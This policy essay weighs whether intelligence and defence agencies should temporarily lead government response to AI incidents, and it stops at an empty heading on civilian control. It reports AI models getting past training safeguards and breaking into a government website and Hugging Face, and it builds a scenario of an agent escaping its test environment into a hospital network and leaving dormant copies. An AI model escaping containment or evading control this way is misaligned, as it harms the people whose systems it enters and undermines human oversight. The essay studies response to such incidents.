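# Security agencies as interim responders to AI incidents

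## First response, regulation and the shortage of civil capacity

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or theft causes serious harm or comes close to it. First response is the government's work in the first hours to weeks after detection: taking the report, working out what happened, helping contain it and warning whoever may be next. Where the civil body that should do this work lacks the staff, powers or information, a government could temporarily assign it to a security agency, meaning an intelligence, defence or national security police body. The main questions are whether it should, for which incidents, and how a civil body would get the job back. Few authors argue for or against the idea directly. Most of the relevant writing is about cyber security, the testing of AI models or emergency powers, and applies to AI incidents only by inference.

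Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step) has escaped its developer's test environment and entered a hospital's network. It is early on a Saturday, and an engineer at the company has just noticed odd traffic in the logs. The hospital has noticed nothing. This case is invented but plausible. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that a rogue OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

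The company can stop the agent's processes on its own machines and has the record of what the agent was trying to do, but it cannot see the hospital's systems. The hospital can disconnect from the internet, though this would do its patients some harm, and it doesn't know what to look for. Neither knows whether the agent left code behind or passed through other hospitals on the way. Someone has to combine their information, but no AI regulator has staff on call, so it is unclear who would take the engineer's report and who would act on it.

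### Four different jobs

Arguments about who should "oversee" AI tend to run four jobs together, and the hospital needs only one of them on Saturday morning.

Testing before release measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The testers work in a controlled setting with a developer who has agreed to take part, and they have some time. EO 14409, the US executive order of June 2026 on AI security, allows the government up to thirty days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that testing and sharing threat information will not by themselves prevent a cyber catastrophe, which seems right. An earlier test result might help a responder guess what the agent in the hospital can do, but the responder would still have to remove it.

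First response, by contrast, begins when harm is already under way, information is poor and time is short, so a roughly correct response within hours is more useful than an exactly correct one a month later.

Criminal investigation aims to find and prosecute a culprit. American cyber policy calls this "threat response" and uses "asset response" for helping a victim contain the damage and recover. The two can conflict. For example, an investigator may want to leave an intruder on a hospital's network for another day to see where it goes, while the hospital wants it removed immediately. Investigation is also harder when an AI agent attacks without being told to, because there may be no culprit in the usual sense.

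Regulation means making and enforcing rules for AI companies under public law. The process takes months or years and gives the company a right to be heard. These are good qualities in a regulator, but they make it slow to respond to an incident. A company will also be guarded in what it says during an incident to a body that can later fine it, a problem familiar from cyber security.

So a body can be very good at one of these jobs and unsuited to the next. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey of the American agencies, describes OpenAI and others objecting to putting model evaluation inside an intelligence agency and asking for a civil body to do it instead. Their objection is about testing, so one could agree with it entirely and still want the intelligence agency to answer the engineer's call. One could also want the agency to test models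 but not to answer the call.

### The bodies that could respond

A signals intelligence agency intercepts communications and often also protects the state's own networks. America's National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the defence department and has, by Horizon's account, one of the government's largest pools of technical cyber talent. Britain's GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which already helps British organisations respond to cyber attacks. An agency of this kind would probably make sense of the hospital's logs faster than anyone else. But it works in secret, and it may have its own uses for a newly found software flaw that other hospitals need to know about immediately.

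Domestic security services and national police have investigators across the country and can ask a judge for a warrant. In the United States, the FBI leads the investigation of cyber intrusions, and its priorities are those of an investigator. Armed forces also have cyber units, such as US Cyber Command, whose commander is also the director of the NSA. Their skills would be most useful if an AI agent were running on a hostile state's servers, and much less useful in a civilian hospital ward at home.

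Among civil bodies, a cyber agency such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) exists to help victims and warn others, and does not have to build a prosecution or spy on a foreign target. An emergency management office knows how to move patients and find generators when systems stay down, but can contribute little to explaining why an AI agent acted as it did. An AI testing institute can help more with that explanation, because its staff may know the model involved, but it has little to offer on emergency logistics. A regulator can compel a company to hand over information if the law allows it and staff are available to issue the demand.

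On this description, the civil cyber agency looks like the natural first responder, with the testing institute supporting it, but these bodies are in a poor state.

### Measuring the capacity to act

A body needs five things to take the engineer's call, and an outsider can check for each of them. It needs the legal power to make a company or a victim act, technical staff who can read an agent's logs, and secure facilities with cleared people who can handle classified intelligence or a company's model. It also needs to operate round the clock and have access to what the company knows. Strength in one area does not make up for the lack of another. An institute with excellent engineers, for example, cannot help on a Saturday if nobody is there to answer the phone.

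**CISA** is the largest of the civil candidates, but its size is disputed. MeriTalk's *Mullin* (June 2026) gave the latest reported total as 2,389 employees, down 28% from about 3,300 in January 2025. Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) carried a Democratic congressman's figures from November, which showed a 35% fall from nearly 3,400 to roughly 2,200. The usual description, "about a third", is roughly consistent with both. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress in June that the agency needs 2,800 people. By the congressman's account, Mullin could not say at a hearing in November how many fully onboarded employees it had.

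CISA has begun to rebuild its workforce. In September, some 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire more than 400 others and no longer had to observe the usual hiring limits (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). Adding all 600 to the congressman's figure of 2,200 would give Mullin's 2,800, though the White House gave no total. The hiring is hard to reconcile with the administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027, which would abolish about 867 posts and cut $385 million (MeriTalk, *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*). The Brennan Center put the proposed cut at $700 million.

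Staff numbers are only a rough guide to how much help the hospital would get. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) notes that those who left included the driving force behind CISA's ransomware warning programme, and warning the next victim is a good part of first response. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported in February 2026 that the division dealing with businesses, foreign governments and state and local authorities had in effect closed, and that organisations that used to call CISA were trying industry alliances and outside consultants instead. Many of its sources were anonymous. Mullin maintains that the agency has "not missed a mission", and even a critic of the cuts, Senator Elissa Slotkin, described CISA spotting a threat to water systems in July 2026 and going out to brief the people affected.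 In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, the legislature's auditor, to assess the effects of the cuts. Until it reports, it is not known how much losing a third of its staff has reduced CISA's ability to respond.

CISA does better on the other measures than its reputation suggests. It has long run a round-the-clock operations centre, and it has a programme for working with leading AI companies on cyber defence. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it has no comparable power over a private hospital or an AI developer. Its political standing is weak, as shown by its absence from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force announced in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

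CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the testing unit of the US Commerce Department. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses the older name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put its funding for the year at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The article said that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law and provide at most $20 million (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

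A small unit can still be useful in an emergency if it is stable, but CAISI has not been. Its director lasted only days in April, his replacement left after a few months, and in November the head of its parent institute was still standing in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited another outlet. CAISI has access to company models through voluntary agreements, and testing models before release does not require a duty officer at weekends.

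The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows what CAISI might look like with more funding. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News put the budget ratio at eight to one, but counted only CAISI's regular $10 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute another £120 million. The difference in resources shows in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents, which list several weaknesses that UK AISI found in their recent models and none found by CAISI.

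The institute's access to those models is less secure than its budget. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until Americans had tested them. Testing had resumed by 12 October, after talks with the White House. Because the institute normally needs the company's goodwill and a foreign government's consent to see a model, it cannot count on seeing the logs in a crisis.

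It also has no regulatory powers, and the pending British legislation may not provide those needed in the hospital case. Ministers said in October that they would look at incident reporting under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty might fall only on the "victims", the operators of essential services. The hospital would then have to report an intrusion it had not noticed, while the company that had noticed it would have no duty to report it.

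The British government does at least treat response as a separate job. According to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*, it has said that serious incidents with AI agents could unfold faster than existing mechanisms can handle. It has set the culture department, the NCSC and UK AISI to work on containment, and the October Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported the sum but not which body would host the unit. The host matters because a unit inside the NCSC would belong to an intelligence agency from the start.

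**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator of the four. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it without undue delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The Office therefore has much stronger legal powers and rights to information than the other three. These powers don't show how many engineers it could put on a case over a weekend, or whether they could handle another state's classified intelligence.

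The Commission can compel a company to cooperate, UK AISI knows the models, and CISA takes calls for help, but none of them could do the whole job for the hospital alone. Vinh Nguyen wrote of model testing that "The government cannot assess what it cannot see" (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*). This applies even more to an incident, because the evidence may be gone within days.

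Governments under pressure tend to give work to whichever agencies still have staff. Matthew Ferren, in the same piece, suspected that this explains the US Treasury's surprisingly large role in the June order, since the Treasury may be one of the few places where institutional capacity remains. The NSA is another, because it largely escaped the steep cuts made to CISA. The shortage that makes a security agency look necessary is therefore partly the government's own doing, and the same government would have to be trusted to end it.

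### What would make the role interim

A security agency's role is temporary in practice, not just in name, when there is a named civil body to take over, a date for the handover, and a test of whether that body is ready.

CISA's recovery shows why a government needs all of them. In June, Mullin expected the rebuilding to take about twelve months, perhaps more, after the Senate confirmed a director. By 19 November the nominee had only just had his hearing, and he did not commit to hiring more staff, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. An NSA role due to end "when CISA is ready" would have lasted five months longer without anybody deciding to extend it. A fixed end date alone could return the work to an agency that still cannot do it. CISA would pass a test that counts only staff at 2,800 people, even if none of them could read an agent's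 logs. The five measures make a better test, especially if the successor has to demonstrate them in an exercise.

The evidence on whether any government would keep to such terms varies in quality. The arguments for and against come first, because they determine what we need to find out, followed by the laws on what security agencies may already do. Earlier interim roles are the nearest thing to a record of handovers. Preparedness studies and exercises show how officials expect to behave, and we can compare this with who actually responded to the AI incidents of 2026. The American arrangement, with security officials in the lead since June 2026, is the closest thing to a live trial, but it is only months old.

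## The case for letting security agencies act first

The case for letting a security agency act first is scattered across different works, mostly by people writing about other subjects. These writers want the government to respond quickly to AI incidents, but few say which agency should do it, so the choice of the NSA or GCHQ is usually an inference. Five arguments support that choice, and some are much stronger than others.

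### Speed

An AI incident can do most of its damage within hours. Only an agency that already has staff on duty, and someone with the authority to give them orders, can respond that fast. Security agencies have both and most civil agencies don't, so a security agency should act first.

The first premise has decent support. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, wrote that some AI systems could escape control faster than people make decisions. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, described a scenario in which a company loses control of a system that speeds up its own development. The US government then has 48 hours to halt the work, secure the model and bring AI experts together with national security experts.

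The premise about civil bodies is weaker, because some of them can also respond quickly. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that AI companies report incidents within 24 hours to a government agency, which he did not name, and that the agency coordinate containment. His subject is national security, but he modelled his proposal on regimes run by the civil bodies that oversee aviation, nuclear power and biological research. By his account, the Federal Aviation Administration shut American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. The governor of Pennsylvania, by contrast, took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Both were civil authorities, which suggests that speed depends less on the kind of agency than on whether it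 has a clear power and has prepared to use it.

If an incident moves faster than people can make decisions, the NSA will be too slow as well. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which someone has to install beforehand. He wants "national security-level authorization" for the drastic steps needed against an AI system that is working to evade control, such as shutting down networks. That requirement covers who must approve such steps, but not who should take the engineer's call.

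The AI company may be the fastest responder, since it can stop its own system without asking anyone. A rule that companies contain incidents and notify the government is therefore a serious alternative to relying on an agency, but it fails when the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI apparently did not know for about a week, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ortega's version of the rule would also miss the agent in the hospital, which escaped from a test, because it would cover only systems already released to the public.

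### Secret information

The second argument for letting security agencies lead is that responders cannot understand some incidents without intelligence, above all about who is behind them. Security agencies collect that intelligence and employ people cleared to read it.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, comes close to making this case. It argues that AI companies know best how their models work, while the government has unique information about cyber, nuclear and biological threats. It gives the example of Anthropic, which has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, to assess whether the company's models pose nuclear risks. Responding to an incident could require the same kind of help. For example, if an unknown party is running an AI agent on servers abroad,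 intercepting communications may be the only way to identify that party.

But this shows only that the agency must share what it knows, not that it must be in charge. The hospital's technicians need the malicious server's address so that they can block it, not an account of how the NSA found it. A civil body with a few cleared staff can read the secret report and pass the address on. Secrecy may even slow the response, because the people who have to act, such as hospital technicians or a water company's staff, rarely have clearance, and somebody must approve a warning before they can see it.

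The reply doesn't cover cases where the right next step depends on secret information. Disconnecting the hospital might alert an attacker whom the agency is watching in ten other networks, or the agency might be able to disable the attacker's servers within the hour. In those cases, whoever is making the decisions has to know what the agency knows.

### Skill, tools and ties with the companies

Tracing an intruder through a network is hard, but signals intelligence agencies do it all the time, and CISA has lost many people who could. Even critics of the NSA's role in EO 14409 accept that the agency has the skill. In CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a commentary on the order, Daniel Remler wrote that the NSA "certainly has technical capacity and expertise" before asking why CAISI was not at the centre instead. He was discussing the assessment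 of models, but the same skill would apply to the hospital's logs.

Security agencies' expertise would only partly carry over to AI incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that firewalls, malware detection and similar tools are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system. One reason, according to Gruetzemacher, is that a system that resists control might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again once the responders relax. Finding those copies takes someone who hunts intruders and someone who knows how the model tends to behave, and the second person probably works for the developer or a testing institute.

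Most of the expertise a civil body would need is outside government, and federal hiring usually takes months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Temporary recruits can help only if the civil body has signed them up and cleared them before the incident. Recruitment is therefore a good way to end a security agency's interim role, but it is too slow to avoid relying on one in the near term.

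Better tools are a related advantage. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) cites a presidential memorandum of 5 June that promises national security staff the most capable AI models "without delay". It contrasts this with the experience of Hugging Face's investigators, who ran into the safety controls on commercial AI services. An agency with unrestricted models might well work through the hospital's logs faster. But the government decides who gets those models, and it could give them to CISA or a hospital's security contractor just as easily.

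The argument from existing ties is the weakest of the five. Its premise is that a company will call people it already knows, and that security agencies know the AI companies well. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, does have such ties through the $200 million contracts it awarded leading AI companies in July 2025. But in February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. If an Anthropic engineer wanted to report an incident to the NSA, the company's lawyers might well advise waiting. CAISI also has agreements with the companies, but no history of such disputes with them.

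### Nobody in charge

The last argument's main premise is that "reporting is not response", as The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, puts it. California, New York and the EU have laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, it says, but no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The other premises are that someone must lead, that no civil body can do so yet and that a security agency can. If a flawed responder is better than none for a few weeks, the agency should have the job for now.

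This is the only one of the five arguments that supports a specifically interim role, because it applies only until CISA recovers. The NSA will still be fast, secretive and skilled after that, so an official who defends a temporary role mainly on those grounds is in effect giving a reason to make it permanent.

An emergency management office could also fill the gap. Its staff are used to leading responses to events they are not expert in. California's 2025 frontier AI law already has companies report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters. Such an office could get the developer, CISA and the NSA onto one call, but it could not judge which of them was right about the agent. A White House coordinator would have the same difficulty.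 According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the National Cyber Director's office exists so that someone is responsible when cyber risks cut across agencies, but some officials and people in industry doubt that the present director has the expertise.

The best reply is that a civil body can lead while a security agency helps. CISA could keep the lead and borrow analysts from the NSA, which would answer most of the arguments based on skill and secrecy. Britain does something similar. A lead government department directs its emergency response, and the NCSC, part of GCHQ, "plays a central role in crisis response", according to the foreign affairs institute Chatham House. A committee of the UK Parliament has asked witnesses whether the lead-department model still suits interconnected risks. Borrowing works only if the civil body has enough people to direct the analysts it borrows.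 CISA, even at two-thirds of its former size, probably has enough for one hospital, but CAISI probably doesn't.

A security agency also cannot use a legal power that no part of government has. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, believes the UK government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. If no minister can order a company to shut down a model, giving the job to GCHQ would not create that power. In the United States, only Congress can create and fund an independent authority for AI, as the Brennan Center notes, so an interim role meant to last until one exists could continue for a long time.

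All five arguments are predictions of what an agency would do, based on what it has. The NSA has staff on duty, but they may be watching foreign networks and have no procedure for a call from an AI company. GCHQ may know about the software flaw that let the agent in, but its skills don't show how quickly it would tell the next hospital. Likewise, civil bodies' shortages don't prove that they would fail. Only real incidents, exercises and earlier handovers can settle such points. The arguments also cover only the benefits. One drawback to weigh against these is mandate creep, the growth of an agency's powers beyond the emergency.

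### Five kinds of incident

A security agency's advantages vary a great deal with what has gone wrong.

The advantages of letting security agencies act first are greatest when the threat is a foreign state stealing a model's weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the system without its developer. Wasil and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could discover the plan in intercepted communications and that the government could "defend forward", which means disrupting the thief's own cyber operations before the theft. Civil bodies are not equipped to do either. But security agencies are much less useful after the theft, because nobody can recall the copy, and Wasil and colleagues conclude that most of the preparation should go into prevention. In their scenario, the thief probably has help from a company insider. The FBI and the company's security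 staff would be responsible for catching that person, and the NSA's interception of communications might add little.

When an agent is loose in other people's networks, how much a security agency can help depends largely on where the agent came from. If the developer is known, as in the hospital case, its records show what the agent was trying to do, and there may be no secret to uncover. The agency then adds skilled staff and may be able to see other networks the agent has entered, but it lacks knowledge of the model and has no ordinary working relationship with the hospital. If nobody knows who is running the agent, or a hostile state is, the agency's intelligence becomes much more valuable. Hugging Face seems not to have known at first who was responsible, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were. An agency might have traced the models sooner, but containing them was ordinary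 security work, and Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and fixed the flaws itself. It also told the police.

When an AI model helps someone with a biological weapon, there are two incidents to handle. While the person is still using the model to plan or make the weapon, intelligence officers and national security police are the right people to find and stop them. Once the weapon has infected anyone, the responses Ortega lists are faster vaccine production, social distancing and other emergency powers. Health authorities do that work, and they need public trust and open reporting, which signals intelligence agencies are not known for. Some cases call for neither police nor health authorities. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin to get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*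 describes how Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, some of which were still incomplete a month later. A security agency could have advised on how dangerous the toxins were, but the screening companies had to install the patches.

A failure in financial markets is faster than any of these and leaves a security agency the least time to help. Gruetzemacher describes AI agents competing so quickly that they drain the money available for trading before anyone can step in. An exchange can halt trading and a central bank can lend, but the NSA can do neither. Horizon notes that the US Treasury also has an office that coordinates incident response in the financial sector. A security agency could help if the failure turned out to be sabotage, but waiting to find out would be a mistake because the first steps are the same either way.

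The case for letting security agencies act first barely applies to discriminatory or harmful consumer systems. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* reported a warning in 2024 that Britain's technology department might miss incidents such as bias in widely used models, failures of AI in public services, or harm from AI companions and therapists. These incidents can be grave, and a chatbot that encourages suicide needs to be withdrawn the same day. But the developer can withdraw it, and a regulator can compel the developer to do so where the law allows. The evidence lies in complaints and records of private conversations, which few people would want an intelligence agency to collect.

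### Four conditions for an interim role

The case for putting a security agency in charge is strongest when four conditions all hold, and under each condition one of the replies above fails.

1. There is a hostile actor or a live intrusion, because dealing with these is what security agencies are skilled at.
2. Serious harm will follow within hours or days. With more time, a civil body can recruit, borrow staff or ask a court for an order.
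3. The decisions depend on classified information that the agency cannot usefully pass on in a shortened form.
4. No civil body is able to act, even with borrowed help.

The fourth condition is what makes the role interim. Without it, the other three justify asking the agency for help under a civil lead. The five kinds of incident compare as follows:

| Incident | Hostile actor or live intrusion | Harm within hours or days | Classified information needed | No civil body able to act |
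|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by a state | Yes | The copying, yes; the harm may come later | Usually | Usually |
| Agent intruding into networks | Yes | Often | If its controller is unknown or a state | Depends on the country |
| Help with a biological weapon | While the plot is live | Days to weeks | Sometimes | Not once people are ill |
| Failure in financial markets | Only if sabotage | Yes, perhaps minutes | Rarely | No |
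| Harmful consumer systems | Rarely | Sometimes | No | No, though some lack powers |

The table is based on reasoning about each type, not on recorded cases. The conditions would also be harder to apply during an incident than on paper. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so two officials could disagree in good faith about the second condition. CNAS warned in 2025 that it may be unclear whether AI caused an incident. A "live intrusion" is at least visible in the logs before anyone knows who is responsible.

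The third condition is the hardest to judge fairly, because often only the agency knows whether it holds a relevant secret. It could claim the lead by saying that it does, and a civil official couldn't check. Someone outside the agency, with clearance, must be able to review the information and reject the claim. The fourth condition is easier to judge fairly, because a government can use the five measures of capacity to test its civil bodies before any incident.

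In the hospital case, the first two conditions hold on Saturday. The third doesn't, because the developer is known and has the agent's records. The fourth probably doesn't either, if the hospital is American and CISA can borrow a few analysts. CISA should therefore lead, with the NSA helping. If the logs show by Monday that a foreign intelligence service has taken control of the agent, and the NSA already has access to that service's servers, the case for moving the lead to the NSA is much stronger.

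## Mandate creep and the loss of civilian control: the case against

If the lead in the hospital case moves to the NSA on Monday, someone has to move it back later. Critics of security agencies would worry about mandate creep, the expansion of an agency's tasks or powers, and about the loss of civilian control. Civilian control means that elected officials, legislatures, courts and civil departments direct and review security agencies. Either problem can occur without the other, since an interim role could last for decades under close supervision, or end on time after a year of decisions that nobody outside the agency could check. Most of the critics were writing about terrorism, war or the testing of models, not incident response.

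### How a temporary job becomes permanent

Suppose Congress gives the NSA the job of first response for one year while CISA rebuilds. Congress pays for NSA duty officers to take calls from AI companies, and some of the best candidates are people CISA was hoping to hire. By spring the companies have set up secure lines to the NSA, obtained clearances for a few engineers and put the agency's number in their emergency plans. These preparations are prudent, but along with the NSA's hiring they make a later switch to CISA more expensive.

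In the autumn Congress has to decide whether it still needs the NSA in the role, and most of the evidence is secret. The NSA might report that it handled nine incidents and that classified intelligence was essential in six of them, and few members of Congress could check. The members who write the budget see that the NSA is already doing the work and see little reason to pay CISA to learn it. Without that money, CISA fails its readiness test, and Congress extends the NSA's role for another year. Between large incidents, the NSA's new staff take on smaller ones, such as a chatbot that helped with a fraud, until "AI incident" covers many cases Congress never had in mind. The larger caseload then becomes the justification for the next year's funding.

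Mandate creep can happen without anyone wanting more power, but it isn't inevitable. Congress could fund CISA from the start, and the NSA might be glad to give the job up, because helping hospitals at weekends takes staff away from spying on foreign governments. An agency is more likely to hold on to work that brings in money or useful information, so whether the NSA keeps the job depends a lot on how valuable the incident reports are to it.

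Emergency powers have followed a similar path. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argued that temporary measures against violent threats tend to become routine, partly because officials get used to working with fewer restraints. He cited another scholar's account of Ireland, which has five steps:

1. The legislature passes an emergency law against terrorism.
2. The police stretch the law, but still use it only against terrorism.
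3. The public, the legal profession and the judges accept this.
4. The police use the same powers against ordinary criminals.
5. The legislature writes the powers into ordinary criminal law.

In Ireland, judges and the public at least had a chance to object at the third step. If the NSA stretched its role in secret, judges and the public in the US might not get that chance. Gross's examples are good evidence that temporary powers can become permanent, but he doesn't count how many emergency powers lapsed on time, so we can't tell from his work how often this happens.

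### Duration, powers, tasks and data

A role can grow in four ways, and a government that prevents one of them can easily miss the others.

In the most familiar form of mandate creep, emergency powers stay in force for longer and longer. In September 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that came close to martial law, aimed mainly at the Jewish community. An assembly of Jewish lawyers condemned them as a grave danger to freedom, but the new State of Israel kept them. In 1951 Menachem Begin, the leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. His own government later reformed the rules on detention but argued that a country under siege could not give up special measures. Almost all the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote, more than fifty years after the British issued them.

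Emergency powers can grow from one crisis to the next even when they expire on schedule. Gross compares them to a medicine that a patient needs in ever larger doses, because the government starts each response from what it did in the last crisis. Each step could be reasonable given the one before it. In the first AI incident, the NSA might ask a company for its logs. If the company in the second incident is slow to answer, Congress might let the agency demand them. By the third, officials might be arguing about whether the NSA may shut down a model without anyone else's approval.

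Growth in tasks means using the same power for a new purpose. Israeli governments used their power to issue emergency regulations sparingly, and mainly for security, until the early 1970s. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar whom Gross cites found that compulsory work orders had a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could use them to avoid negotiating. Similarly, if an agency handles AI companies' emergencies well, ministers might ask it to vet the companies' staff, or to decide which hospitals may use which models, simply because it is responsive.

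Measures aimed at one group can also come to affect others. In 1988 the British government limited the right to silence in Northern Ireland. It said the target was terrorists, but the order applied to every suspect there. In 1994 Parliament extended almost the same provisions to the rest of the country. According to Gross, people who had not objected to the original order found it hard to object to the extension.

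Unlike the other three, growth in the uses of data can continue after the role has ended. On Saturday the NSA copies the hospital's network records and the agent's logs, which probably include patients' details. If CISA takes over in December, the NSA still has the copies unless someone deletes them. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, stops further collection but does not affect data the agency already has.

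### What the word "security" does

The Danish international relations scholar Ole Wæver offered an explanation of why such roles grow. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he wrote that calling something a security problem is a speech act, a statement that does something, like a bet or a promise. When a representative of the state calls a development a matter of security, the state claims a "special right" to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Because the people who run the state decide what counts as a security problem, they can use the label to take control of an issue.

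Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the book treats security as the act of presenting an issue, whether military, environmental, economic, societal or political, as an urgent matter of life and death. In the definition that E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes from the book, someone presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something valued, others endorse that view, and their endorsement permits emergency measures that the ordinary rules would forbid.

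An official could accurately describe the agent in the hospital as a faulty product, a computer intrusion or a threat to national security. Calling it a faulty product would lead to a recall and involve a regulator, while calling it a national security threat would bring in the NSA and its secrecy. Wæver also warned that once "security" includes welfare, the environment and every other human need, it covers the whole political agenda. "AI incident" could widen in the same way, because its definition depends on serious harm and somebody will consider almost any harm serious.

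The theory explains how the label works but can't settle whether a particular use of it is wrong. Wæver defined a security problem fairly narrowly, as one that could undercut the political order within a state. An agent in one hospital wouldn't qualify, while one that has disabled a country's power grid might. But he thought that elites decide in practice, so the definition offers little protection against an official who wants to stretch it. The theory also leaves out budgets, even though the role in the NSA story above becomes permanent mainly through hiring and funding, without anyone having to make a speech.

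Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought that, in the long run, issues are better handled through ordinary politics than as emergencies. Handing incident response over to CISA would return it to ordinary politics.

### Can a constitution keep an emergency short?

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, accepted that emergency measures outlast the need for them and tried to design a way to prevent this. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed that after a terrorist attack the executive could act alone for a week or two at most. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any further period 80%. Extending the emergency would therefore get harder over time, not easier as in the NSA story.

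Ackerman's historical examples suggest that the rules on renewal matter more than the end date. Roman dictators served for at most six months and their terms could not be renewed. By his account, there were about ninety of them over three hundred years, and none overstayed. Israel's law limits a state of emergency to a year, but a simple majority can renew it indefinitely, and when he wrote, the country had been in one since its creation.

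Ackerman's timetable would suit a short panic better than a shortage of staff. Mullin expected rebuilding CISA to take about a year. If the NSA filled in for that long, its role would need the support of 80% of Congress from about the seventh month. It probably wouldn't get that support, and the job would go back to a half-rebuilt CISA. Ackerman wanted emergency powers to end whether or not everyone felt ready, which makes sense for detention without trial, but someone would still have to respond to incidents as soon as the NSA's role ended.

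Tribe and Gudridge (2004) raised another objection to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They argued that once an emergency label exists, politicians will find it hard not to use it. They imagined terrorists killing a dozen people in a shopping mall. Few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count as an emergency. Politicians would find it just as hard to tell patients' families that an intrusion at their hospital did not merit calling in the NSA.

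They also doubted that counterterrorism required sweeping short-term powers. Much of the useful work is dull and continuous, like translating and comparing information, and they thought it might need "narrow but constant power". First response to AI incidents is much the same. The hospital needs someone who can read logs and warn others every weekend of the year, and very little of that work requires exceptional powers. If they are right, the government should permanently fund a small civilian service for incidents and reserve the NSA for the rare cases that need it.

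Gross's more radical answer was to leave the law as it is and let officials break it openly in an extreme case, after which the public could approve what they did or punish them for it. That way, no exception is written into law for later officials to use. Ackerman replied that once officials publicly embrace lawlessness, it could escalate into permanent arbitrary rule. The idea is also hard to apply to the NSA or GCHQ, because it works only if officials admit what they did, and intelligence agencies are among the least likely bodies to do so.

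### Objections about civilian control

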